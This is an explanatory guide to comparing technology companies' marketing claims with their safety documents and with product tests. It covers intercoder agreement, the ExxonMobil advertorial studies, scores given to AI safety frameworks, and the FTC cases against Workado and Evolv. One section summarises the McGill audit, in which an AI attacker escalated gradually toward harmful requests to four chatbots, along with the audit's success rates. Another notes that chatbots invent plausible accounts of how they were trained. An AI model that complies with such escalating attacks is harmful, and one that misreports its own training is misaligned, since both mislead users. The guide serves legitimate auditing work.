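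Three grades of severity are enough for most projects. A mismatch is low if it probably wouldn't change what a reader does, medium if it could lead a customer to buy the wrong product or pay too much, and high if somebody could be injured or lose money or legal rights. The contradiction about checking is high because a patient could take the wrong dose. The omission is also high. The claim about 40 languages is medium if hospitals use the software only for appointment letters, and high if they use it for medication, so coders need to record the use they assumed alongside the grade.

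A claim may matter even if the other document has no matching claim. If the system card had warned that the software often confuses milligrams and micrograms, and the brochure had not mentioned units, the coder should pair the warning with the brochure's offer to translate medication instructions. But a brochure can't list every limit in a long system card, so a missing warning counts as an omission only if it affects a use the company is promoting.

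### Getting the same answer twice

The coders should write the rules in a codebook that defines each type and explains how to classify borderline cases. For example, an untested language might count as a scope mismatch, while a language in which the developer found many errors might count as a known limit. The coders should test the codebook on a few documents outside the study, fix the unclear rules, and then stop changing it. If they change a rule later, they have to recode everything they classified under the old one.

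Two people should then classify the pairs without seeing each other's answers. The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of pairs on which they gave the same answer, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pairs on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each of them used each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 pairs into "mismatch" and "no mismatch":

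| | Coder B: mismatch | Coder B: no mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: mismatch | 30 | 10 |
| Coder A: no mismatch | 5 | 55 |

They agree on 85 pairs, so pₒ is 0.85. Coder A used "mismatch" for 40% of the pairs and Coder B for 35%, so by chance they would both choose it 0.40 × 0.35 = 14% of the time. They would both choose "no mismatch" 0.60 × 0.65 = 39% of the time. These add up to a pₑ of 0.53, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.68. Many researchers would call that substantial agreement, though the cut-offs are conventions. With all seven types, the formula is the same, and pₑ is the sum of the chance agreement for each type.

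Kappa matters most when mismatches are rare. If each coder finds five mismatches in 100 pairs and only two are the same, the coders still agree on 94 pairs. Kappa is only 0.37, because in 92 of those 94 pairs neither coder found a mismatch. A report that gave only the 94% would hide that the coders disagreed about most of the mismatches they found.

The coders can settle disagreements by discussion or ask a third person, but they should publish the kappa calculated before that discussion. They also need to check the earlier steps, since kappa covers only the pairs they were both given. For example, they can each extract claims from the same ten pages and count how many they both found. High agreement doesn't prove that the coders are right, because two people can apply a bad rule in the same way.

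The investigator should also set the sampling rule before reading the documents closely. The rule might cover every launch post, brochure and advertisement the company published within 90 days of a release, or a random 50 if there are too many. Otherwise the investigator may be tempted to collect the three worst brochures and present them as typical. The investigator can still report a single bad brochure, but should not use it to estimate how often the company exaggerates.

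### The ExxonMobil study

Researchers have similarly compared the marketing of 119 medical devices with their clearance documents, but the most instructive model is a study of ExxonMobil, because critics tested almost every choice the researchers made. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) asked whether ExxonMobil had told the public something different from what its own scientists and managers wrote. They collected 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles) from *The New York Times*.

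For each document they recorded whether it acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and caused by humans, that it is serious, and that it can be solved. One of them coded everything. Both then independently coded a random 36 documents and agreed on 89% of the overall positions on human-caused warming. They reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, a measure similar to kappa that can also handle more than two coders. These were the results on human-caused warming:

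| Kind of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed only doubt. One from 1997 told readers that "the science is not conclusive".

The figure for internal documents depends heavily on one rule. Supran and Oreskes treated doubt about whether the planet was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt about whether humans were responsible as reasonable until 1995, because the UN's climate panel first reached those conclusions in those years. Without this rule, only 3 of the 18 internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming without expressing doubt, while 11 mixed acknowledgement with doubt and 4 expressed only doubt. The rule is fair, since a scientist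 in 1982 had good reason to be uncertain. The contrast remains without it, because 14 of the 18 acknowledged the problem at least in part, compared with 5 of the 26 advertorials.

The internal documents and the advertorials also differ in date. All but two of the internal documents were written before the UN panel's 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. The peer-reviewed papers are the better comparison because company scientists were still publishing them in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the advertorials contradicted them.

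ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous", described its authors as activists, and said they had admitted that their earlier allegations about hidden research were wrong. Supran and Oreskes replied in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) that they had never made those allegations, and that the company was relying on a few sentences from two advertorials already included in the study.

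The company's later objections were more specific. Vijay Swarup, a vice president, complained in the same journal that the sample covered less than 3% of the available advertorials, and that the study had blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. Supran and Oreskes (2020) replied in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* that most of the advertorials had nothing to do with climate change. But their original study had missed some that did. In an addendum, they searched 1,448 advertisements and coded the 267 that might be relevant. For 1989 to 2004, the share expressing doubt was 72% (28 of the 39 that took a position), down from 81% in the original study. Across all years it was 51%.

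The objection about the two companies is serious, because a mismatch between one firm's memos and another firm's advertisements does not show that either firm contradicted itself. Most of the internal documents came from Exxon, while Mobil placed the advertorials before the merger. Supran and Oreskes pointed to a 1983 Mobil report that discussed possible warming of 3 to 6 degrees Fahrenheit, and to advertorials that the merged company ran after 1999. The later advertorials are the stronger answer, since one company was by then responsible for both the science and the advertising. AI investigators face the same problem when a reseller, rather than the developer, writes the brochure.

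ExxonMobil also paid Kimberly Neuendorf, who wrote a textbook on this kind of analysis, to review the study. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*, Neuendorf objected that the coders knew the study's hypothesis, that they had selected the documents inconsistently, and that they had no data on how the public understood the advertorials. In their reply, Supran and Oreskes stressed that the company had paid for the review and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. Both facts are relevant to how much to trust Neuendorf, but neither answers the objection about the coders. Independent coders who don't know the hypothesis would be better, even if they can usually recognize an advertisement by its style.

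A content analysis can show that a company sent different messages to different audiences, but it includes no data on readers, so measuring what they came to believe takes a survey or an experiment.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared 16 temperature projections from the company's scientists with the warming that followed. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. After the first study showed that the company's documents were inconsistent, this one used outside measurements to show that the company's scientists had been largely right.

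### Scoring AI companies

Researchers who score AI companies have mostly measured them against a checklist rather than comparing their safety claims with their sales claims. The scores are still useful for finding safety claims and for seeing how much the results depend on which documents are chosen.

The most detailed of these projects comes from SaferAI, a research organization. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

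Most of the frameworks used discretionary phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. This wording makes it hard to show that a sales claim contradicts the framework.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' promises, regardless of whether the promises had been kept or were any good. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework committed it to sharing test results. A company could also earn points for setting a danger threshold too high to catch anything.

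Stelling and colleagues' ranking also depends on which documents they counted. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on explicit commitments in the frameworks, whereas other assessments include evidence such as research and model cards.

One researcher did the first scoring for three of the four groups of criteria, a second scored the other group, and two more reviewed the results. Reviewing someone else's scores doesn't show how often two people scoring independently would agree. SaferAI had also helped G42, the Emirati company that came third, write its framework. SaferAI disclosed this and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's.

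Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model, was 17%. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. Companies may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, so in the terms of the table above, these zeros are missing evidence rather than broken promises.

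*Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) came closer to comparing rhetoric with practice. Aaronson and Moreno, of George Washington University, read the websites of Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, counted 24 terms such as "safety", "fair" and "oversight" in technical documents from three of the companies, and asked each company's chatbot how it had been trained. None of the four websites named anyone accountable for responsible AI. Their later paper, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), lists the spread of accountability among executives and designers as one reason developers struggle to act on their principles.

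The word count is less convincing. Aaronson and Moreno found 391 uses of their terms in 97,854 words and reported this as .004%, but the correct figure is 0.4%. The university's press release, *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025), repeats the mistake. Even the correct percentage is hard to interpret. More than half of DeepSeek's total came from "open" and related words, which in a technical report may just refer to open-source software. A document could also describe a product's failures honestly and at length without using any of the 24 terms.

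The chatbots' answers are even weaker evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible account of its training without having any record of it. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledged that chatbots only predict likely words, but argued that the answers still reflect the developers' priorities. The model versions also don't match, since they questioned GPT-4o but quoted an OpenAI passage about GPT-4.

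*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), a more recent template, rates a single claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories, including its scope, the evidence for it, and the risk that remains after safeguards. Each category has a weight, and the weights add up to 100. The auditor multiplies each weight by the category's rating divided by four, then adds the results to get the claim's score. Safeguards and remaining risk have the highest weight, 18, so a rating of 2 there contributes 18 × 2/4 = 9 points.

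Samadi tried this on OpenAI's promise to publish information about its safety tests for major releases, and scored the promise 61 out of 100. The score measures how well the document supports the claim, not how safe the model is. Samadi separately labels confidence in the evidence, which was "medium" for OpenAI's promise. This label applies when readers can inspect the methods but key evidence stays inside the company or outsiders have tested only part of it.

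Samadi developed the template alone and presents it as part of a job portfolio, and its weights are approximate. An investigator could still use its categories to fill in the "evidence" and "conditions" fields for safety claims, but should have a second coder test the ratings before publishing scores.

### Automated comparison and AI-washing indices

Reading hundreds of documents is slow, but software can do part of the work. Wang and colleagues had 480 combinations of company and question. For each one, they asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what the company had done since the start of 2023. They read the linked pages themselves and used Perplexity only to supplement their own search.

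Simple keyword matching is less useful because developers organize their documents differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* notes that xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals and resistance to attack, while Meta's for Llama 4 gives more space to environmental impact and fine-tuning. A program looking for the same heading in both would miss a lot. Statistical comparison of whole collections can show differences in emphasis, but these are not the same as contradictions between claims. For example, Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, used algorithms to compare 180 of the company's texts and found that it overemphasized some terms in public, including "risk" and "demand".

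A language model can split documents into claims, suggest which claims to pair and propose a type for each pair. The investigator needs a sample that people have already coded to measure the model's error rate. Suppose two coders find 20 mismatches among 200 pairs. The model flags 30 pairs, and 16 of those are among the coders' 20. It has found 80% of the mismatches (its recall), but only 53% of its flags are correct (its precision).

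For a first search, high recall matters more than high precision, because a person can discard false alarms but will never see the pairs the model missed. The investigator should publish both figures and measure them again after switching models or changing the instructions. They should measure extraction errors separately, since the model can't compare a warning it failed to extract.

Some errors are easy to prevent. The investigator can require the model to copy each claim word for word, then confirm with a text search that the quotation is in the document. A person should read the surrounding paragraph for every mismatch that will be published, because the sentence before the quotation may contain a condition. The investigator should also avoid using a company's own model to judge that company's claims, or at least repeat the work with a competitor's model.

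Numerical indices of AI washing are meant for comparing many companies at once. An analyst can make a simple one by subtracting how much a company does with AI from how much it talks about AI:

W = z(talk) − z(activity)

The two quantities have different units, so each z-score gives a company's distance from the industry average in standard deviations (a measure of how widely companies differ). Suppose a company mentions AI 60 times in its annual report, and the industry average is 40 with a standard deviation of 10. Its z-score for talk is (60 − 40) / 10 = 2. AI specialists make up 3% of its staff, and the average is 4% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so its z-score for activity is (3 − 4) / 2 = −0.5. W is 2 − (−0.5) = 2.5, so the company talks about AI far more than you would expect from its staffing.

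That could be exaggeration, or the company could buy good AI from a supplier and need few specialists of its own. The index is also relative, so if every company in an industry exaggerates equally, they will all score close to zero. The index can help an investigator decide which companies to look at first, but it can't show that any particular claim is false.

### Before publication

The investigator should write down the most plausible innocent explanation for each mismatch and the evidence that would confirm or rule it out. The obvious explanation for the mismatch in Tarn's storage claims is that the company changed its practice. An archived privacy policy shows that Tarn stopped keeping text in June, so the September brochure was correct and the pair should not appear in the published list of mismatches. A later round of tests could explain the mismatch over the 40 languages, but only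 Tarn can supply the results.

The investigator then sends the company both quotations, with the documents' titles and dates and the product version. The letter should ask whether the quotations are accurate and complete, whether both applied to the same version, what evidence supports the sales claim, and whether the company has corrected either document. Asking only whether the company "stands by its safety claims" will get a vague answer. The company needs enough time to consult the people who ran the tests. The investigator should archive every web page before sending the letter.

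It's also worth asking whether any relevant documents are missing. Supran and Oreskes learned of more ExxonMobil advertorials only after publishing, and had to revise their figures. They have since invited the company to release a complete database of them.

A comparison should include the company's answer next to the finding, in the company's own words where possible. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Study says ExxonMobil misled public about dangers of climate change* gives the company's denial in the same entry as the results. In another case, the centre's *Company Response* page records that ExxonMobil did not reply and links to an earlier statement. A company's failure to reply should be reported, but not treated as an admission.

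A general denial should not change how the coders classified a pair. In 2017, ExxonMobil replied that its statements "have been consistent with our understanding of climate science", which does not explain any particular advertorial. ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) again criticized the academic reports in general terms, describing them as "flawed" and part of a coordinated campaign. Swarup's complaint about missing advertorials, however, could be checked by anyone who searched the newspaper's archive.

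Suppose Tarn sends test results for 12 more languages and says it has not tested the other 25. The scope mismatch remains, but the investigator should now report that the company had tested 15 of the 40 languages. Tarn also replies that, for medication instructions, the brochure assumes a hospital pharmacist has already approved the English text. The investigator should print that explanation and add that approving the English text would not catch a translation error.

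## Testing a claim against the product

Tarn, the invented translation company, advertises that its software preserves the meaning of 97% of sentences in all 40 languages, but it has tested only 15 of those languages. No document can show how well the software handles the other 25, so somebody has to run it and check the results. A test can also catch an error that a company repeats in every document. When two documents disagree about something measurable, a test can show which is right.

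Some claims can't be checked by testing the product. Hospitals can't see whether Tarn stores their text, because any storage would happen on Tarn's servers. Only an auditor or a regulator is likely to get the access needed to check.

### A test, step by step

The tester first makes the sales claim measurable. "Preserves the meaning" could become "two bilingual nurses, working separately, agree that a patient would understand the same thing from both versions." The tester also has to decide whether "97% in all 40 languages" means an average or a minimum. If 39 languages scored 98% and one scored 58%, the average would still be 97%, but a hospital would reasonably expect 97% in each. It's best to send this wording to Tarn before the test, so that the company can't object afterward that it meant something else.

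The test should then match the customer's conditions. The tester buys an ordinary account, uses the settings a hospital would, runs the product on real letters with their abbreviations and typing errors, and records the version and date of every run. A copy that Tarn has set up specially may perform better than the one it sells. Benchmark scores in developers' launch posts may overstate a product's performance for the same reason.

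The tester randomly samples letters that a hospital sent last year, with equal numbers for each language, and excludes any that Tarn may have used for training. Medication instructions need a separate sample because errors there do the most harm. Errors tend to cluster within letters, so 400 sentences from 400 letters provide more information than 400 sentences from ten letters.

The tester must set the pass mark before seeing any results. A test measures only a sample, so the result should come with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. The claim fails for that language if the whole interval is below 97% and passes if the whole interval is above 97%. If the interval includes 97%, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs to test more sentences.

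The usual formula for the interval, where p is the share of correct sentences and n is the number tested, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 376 of 400 Vietnamese sentences are correct, or 94%, the interval is about 92% to 96% and the claim fails. If the tester had checked only 50 sentences and found 47 correct, also 94%, the formula would give an upper limit above 100%. Wilson's method works better for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. It would give about 84% to 98%, so the test would be inconclusive.

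Even if every language truly scored 97%, about one of the 40 intervals would fall entirely below 97% by chance. The tester should therefore retest any language that narrowly fails, using new letters, and publish both results.

The report should also state when its findings expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings come with explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Findings from a test of Tarn's version 2.0 would lapse when hospitals move to version 2.1.

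### The rule of three

A test may find no errors at all, but that doesn't mean the error rate is zero. Let p be the true error rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance of completing one trial without an error is 1 − p, so the chance of completing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

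p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 100 trials without an error, the true error rate could therefore still be about 3%.

To support a claim of "one error in 100,000", a tester needs 300,000 trials with no errors, since 3/n must equal 1/100,000. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 474,000 trials. A Texas case over AI summaries of patients' records involved a claimed error rate of this size. If a nurse took two minutes to check each summary, checking 300,000 would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. If the nurse overlooked half the errors, the test would need twice as many summaries.

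Refuting such a claim takes far fewer summaries than confirming it. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the chance of finding two or more errors in 1,000 randomly chosen summaries would be about one in 20,000. A journalist with 1,000 summaries can therefore expose a badly exaggerated claim, though that sample is too small to confirm a true one.

### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

In November 2022, the Arizona company Content at Scale AI, since renamed Workado, began offering a tool for judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company later added a $49 monthly subscription. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and told customers it had trained the tool on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia.

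According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in August 2025, Workado had neither built nor tested the model behind the tool. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from tests on academic text. The students also published results for other kinds of writing, on which the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5% and it recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

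The FTC's press release blurs the difference between those last two figures by calling 53% the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. Accuracy also counts the human-written texts that the model classified correctly. The complaint's comparison to a coin toss is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether a detector will catch AI-written copy, but a coin would also flag half of the human-written texts. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the scores on AI and human text, so if both figures come from the same test, the model was right about more than 74.5% of the human-written texts. Neither the advertisements nor the complaint gives the exact figure, which a student accused of cheating would need.

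Workado's claim may have been true of research abstracts, but the company sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. An investigator could have discovered this mismatch by finding the model's public page and reading the students' results, without running a test.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids it to make claims about detecting AI content without reliable evidence, and lists the test records it must keep. Any tester could use the list as a checklist:

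- the test plan, any changes to it, and the reasons for the chosen measures
- the test data, with its sources and the mix of categories
- how the preparation of the test data differed from that of the training data
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- why the test data suits the product's expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including a table of right and wrong answers in each category

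Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit to independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence were enough. Workado can still rely on its own tests.

### When the thing sought is rare

A detector can miss what it is looking for, or it can raise a false alarm. If the thing is rare, false alarms will greatly outnumber true detections even when the detector is good. Suppose a million passengers walk through a weapons scanner and 100 of them have a gun. The scanner detects 95% of the guns and wrongly flags 4.3% of everyone else:

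| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No gun | 42,996 | 956,904 | 999,900 |

Only about one alarm in 450 is for a gun. In general, if b is the share of people with a gun, s the share of guns detected and f the share of other people flagged, then:

share of alarms that are correct = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

If one passenger in 100 had a gun, about 18% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Readers can't see any of this from an "accuracy" figure, because a scanner that never sounded would be correct for about 99.99% of the million passengers.

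The 4.3% comes from a real trial in the summer of 2024, when New York police tested scanners made by Evolv, a Massachusetts company, at 20 subway stations over 30 days. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, a rate of 4.29%. The scanners also found 12 knives. Police would not say whether these were illegal or were tools that riders may carry, such as pocket knives, according to Stars and Stripes (2024).

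An opinion article published by Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College, used the same data to report a "false positive rate" of 90%, dividing the 118 false alarms by all 130 alarms. The police had divided them by all the scans. Riders would want the police's figure because it gives their chance of a needless search, about one in 23, while the article's figure is more useful to the officers who respond to each alarm. In statistics, "false positive rate" normally means the share of harmless cases flagged, which is very close to what the police reported.

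The trial showed almost nothing about how well the scanners detect guns, because they found none and riders may not have been carrying any. To measure detection, police would have had to send officers through with test guns or search some of the riders who set off no alarm. Police also did not disclose how many riders refused a search or how many officers it took to run the scanners.

Evolv's chief executive had already told investors that subways were not "a good use case" because of interference from the railways, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The trial was therefore a poor test of what Evolv had promised schools.

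### Evolv's scanners in schools

By late 2024, Evolv's Express scanners were in more than 800 US schools. The FTC accused the company of falsely advertising that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. A fair test has to measure missed weapons and false alarms at the same sensitivity setting, because raising the sensitivity reduces missed weapons but increases false alarms.

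In October 2022, a student at a New York State school carried a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner and stabbed another student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%, according to Gizmodo's account of the FTC's court filing. A school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners that found five knives but repeatedly flagged laptops and similar items, NBC Chicago reported.

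Evolv promoted a favourable outside test as validation by a "fully independent third party". NCS4, a sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, organized the test in Ohio in 2021 and published a score of 2.84 out of 3. IPVM, a trade publication on security equipment, then obtained the unpublished version. The university had released it by mistake in response to a records request, according to the television station WCNC Charlotte.

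The unpublished report gave a detection rate of 92% for very small pistols and 53% for knives, and the scanners never detected some of the knives. The published score averaged these results with much easier ones. For example, Evolv got full marks on one test because its tablet displayed a red icon when it lost its connection, and this counted as much as the result for knives.

The sample was small. WCNC Charlotte reported that the scanners missed the pistol on two walkthroughs. If those two misses were the 8% that went undetected, there were 25 walkthroughs, and the 95% interval for detecting that pistol runs from about 75% to 98%. The station also reported that the scanners missed about four in ten knives, while IPVM's figure implies nearly five in ten. By either figure, the scanners did not detect "all weapons".

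IPVM also published drafts of the report with changes proposed by an Evolv vice president. In one draft, the executive changed "will" to "may" in a warning that large items such as laptops "will produce false alerts". The trial had not tested laptops. NCS4 replied that Evolv had only given feedback, that the centre had not edited any ratings, and that the evaluators had approved every change to their comments. But NCS4's director also wrote that such reports are not "a validation of capabilities", which undercuts Evolv's advertising regardless of who edited the report.

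Evolv argued that publishing the details would show people how to get weapons past the scanners. This is a good reason not to publish which knives the scanners miss, but buyers still need the results before they sign. Evolv offered the full report to customers who agreed to keep it confidential. Columbus City Schools in Ohio told WCNC's partner station that it had not received a copy before buying its scanners. The Charlotte district, which had spent about $16.5 million, praised Evolv for being open about the limitations, but neither the district nor Evolv would say when the district learned of the results.

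Charlotte's schools recorded 31 guns in the 2021–22 school year and three in part of the next, after installing the scanners. We can't tell from these counts alone whether students stopped bringing guns or the scanners missed some.

In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv and announced a settlement on the same day. It challenged both the performance claims and the claim that the NCS4 test was independent. The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarized the allegations that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

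The settlement order, filed with the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results without reliable evidence. Schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them, unless they had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, bought 15 or more, or installed additional ones after 45 days of use. These exceptions probably reflect the view that the excluded schools had seen how the scanners performed.

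Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and paid no money to the FTC. In a statement published in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), it welcomed the fact that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is hard to reconcile with the FTC's complaint, which alleged, as Ferguson noted, that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings.

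The case does not seem to have hurt Evolv's sales much. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reported that schools were keeping their scanners. Evolv added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). Investors have had more success than schools in getting money back. Kessler Topaz's *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*, a law firm's page on the case, lists a $15 million settlement for people who bought shares between June 2021 and October 2024. Evolv's *Notice of Proposed Derivative Settlement* (August 2026) describes a proposed settlement of separate lawsuits brought on the company's behalf.

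### McGill's audit of four chatbots

In June 2026, Steel, Owen and Bridgman of McGill University tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI would produce the kinds of content that a Canadian online safety bill classes as harmful (*Online Harms AI Audit*, 2026). They tested the consumer version of each chatbot and, for all except Meta AI, the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own software.

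The researchers chose ten harmful outputs across six categories, including incitement to violence and encouraging children to harm themselves. An AI model played a determined user, starting with an innocent question and gradually pushing toward the harmful request. A second model, from a company outside the audit, judged whether the chatbot had refused and rated its answer from 1 to 5 for how convincing it was and again for how specific it was. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot did not refuse and its answer scored at least 4 on both ratings. The researchers ran each attack up to three times in English and in French, for 420 runs in all, and human editors reviewed the judged transcripts.

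About 35% of the attacks succeeded, but the rate varied by product. Attacks on Anthropic's Haiku model through the API succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 62% for both ChatGPT and Gemini. In the consumer versions, the rate was 5% for Meta AI, 38% for ChatGPT and 67% for Gemini. Claude's consumer version also refused reliably.

Steel and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI's extra safeguards or a difference in models explained ChatGPT's lower rate in the consumer app. They had tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the app was mostly running GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5. A buyer who relied on the API result would also have been wrong about the app.

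The gap between Haiku and Gemini is far too large to be chance, but the results for single requests are much less certain. Gemini's app wrote a detailed account of a fictional 14-year-old's overdose in two of six attempts, a rate with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 70%. One such answer is enough to disprove a claim that a chatbot never produces this material.

The audit has two limits for anyone checking sales claims. The researchers tested the chatbots against the categories in the bill, so the scores don't show whether a company broke a promise to its customers. They also did not measure how often the chatbots refused harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would have had a perfect score. They reasoned that companies already lose customers to competitors when their chatbots refuse too much, but rarely lose them when a chatbot harms a user. That is a sensible choice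 for a study of harm, but a chatbot advertised as both safe and helpful also needs to be tested on harmless requests.

### Auditing the whole company

Outsiders can test only what a company lets them use. The independent auditors that Brundage and colleagues call for would also look at the models a company uses internally, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety. Their January 2026 proposal covers "frontier" developers, whose systems are at most a year behind the best available, and has four "AI Assurance Levels":

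| Level | When it could apply | What the auditors rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Now, for frontier AI generally | Largely information from the company, mainly about a particular system |
| 2 | Soon, for the most advanced companies | More confidential information and fewer of the company's own statements, covering risks across the company |
| 3 | Not yet feasible | Still fewer assumptions, with access to the full range of relevant systems and processes |
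| 4 | Not yet feasible | Enough access to rule out significant deception by the company |

The confidential information could include the inner workings of models, training processes, records of computing use, governance records and interviews with staff. Auditors would get more of it at higher levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, so a company that passed it could still have misled its auditors.

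The proposal covers only some statements to customers. Brundage and colleagues want institutions that ensure AI works "safely and as advertised", but the audits would verify "safety and security claims". Tarn's promise never to store text would be covered. So would its claim that hospitals can send medication instructions unchecked, because the risks auditors would study include errors that harm users. A claim that the software saves nurses two hours a day would probably not be covered. Auditors would also have to ask for the brochures and sales decks, since a safety team may never have seen them.

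Such audits could be expensive, especially if repeated as models change. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors automate many checks, examine slow-changing matters such as governance only periodically, and review the rest after a new release or a serious incident. They also want governments to require audits when buying AI, which would give companies a commercial reason to pay for them. Testing a single sales claim doesn't require a full audit. A school district about to spend millions on scanners could, at little cost, have staff carry test knives through one.

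Companies also have legitimate secrets, including details that would help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards. Under the proposal, a few auditors could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, and directors and sometimes regulators would get the full one. Companies already share secrets this way with financial auditors and potential buyers. But the NCS4 report also had a public and a private version, and the public one left out the worst results. A redacted audit should therefore give the error rate for each claim, even if it withholds the methods that defeated the product.

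Auditors who depend on a company for their income may hesitate to criticize it. The proposed safeguards include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. A new body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Auditors would choose their own measures, and companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. At NCS4, by contrast, the company being tested approved the criteria.

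These rules would make it harder to repeat the conduct the FTC alleged in the Evolv case, but the conflict of interest remains as long as the company pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. Some of them work for organizations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business if audits became standard.

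## When a mismatch counts as deception in law

A test can show that a sales claim is wrong, and a claim pair can show that the company had evidence against it. Whether the company broke the law depends on who received the claim and how they would have understood it. Consumers, investors and government buyers have different legal protections, so a false claim that the speaker believed can be lawful in an investor presentation but unlawful in a consumer brochure.

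### The FTC's three questions

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC defined "deceptive" in a 1983 policy statement, which it summarized in the Federal Register (2016). A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do about the product. The FTC's examples include false spoken statements, so the definition covers a salesperson's promise in a meeting as well as a brochure.

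Tarn, the invented company, tells hospitals in its brochure to send translated medication instructions "with no checking". The FTC would first consider the brochure's "net impression", which is what a reasonable hospital manager would understand from the whole brochure, including anything it implies. A qualification helps the company only if it is prominent and clear enough to correct that impression. Tarn does tell staff to check medication instructions, but only in its system card, which managers who read the brochure may never see. An accurate safety document is therefore a poor defence for a misleading sales document that customers read on its own.

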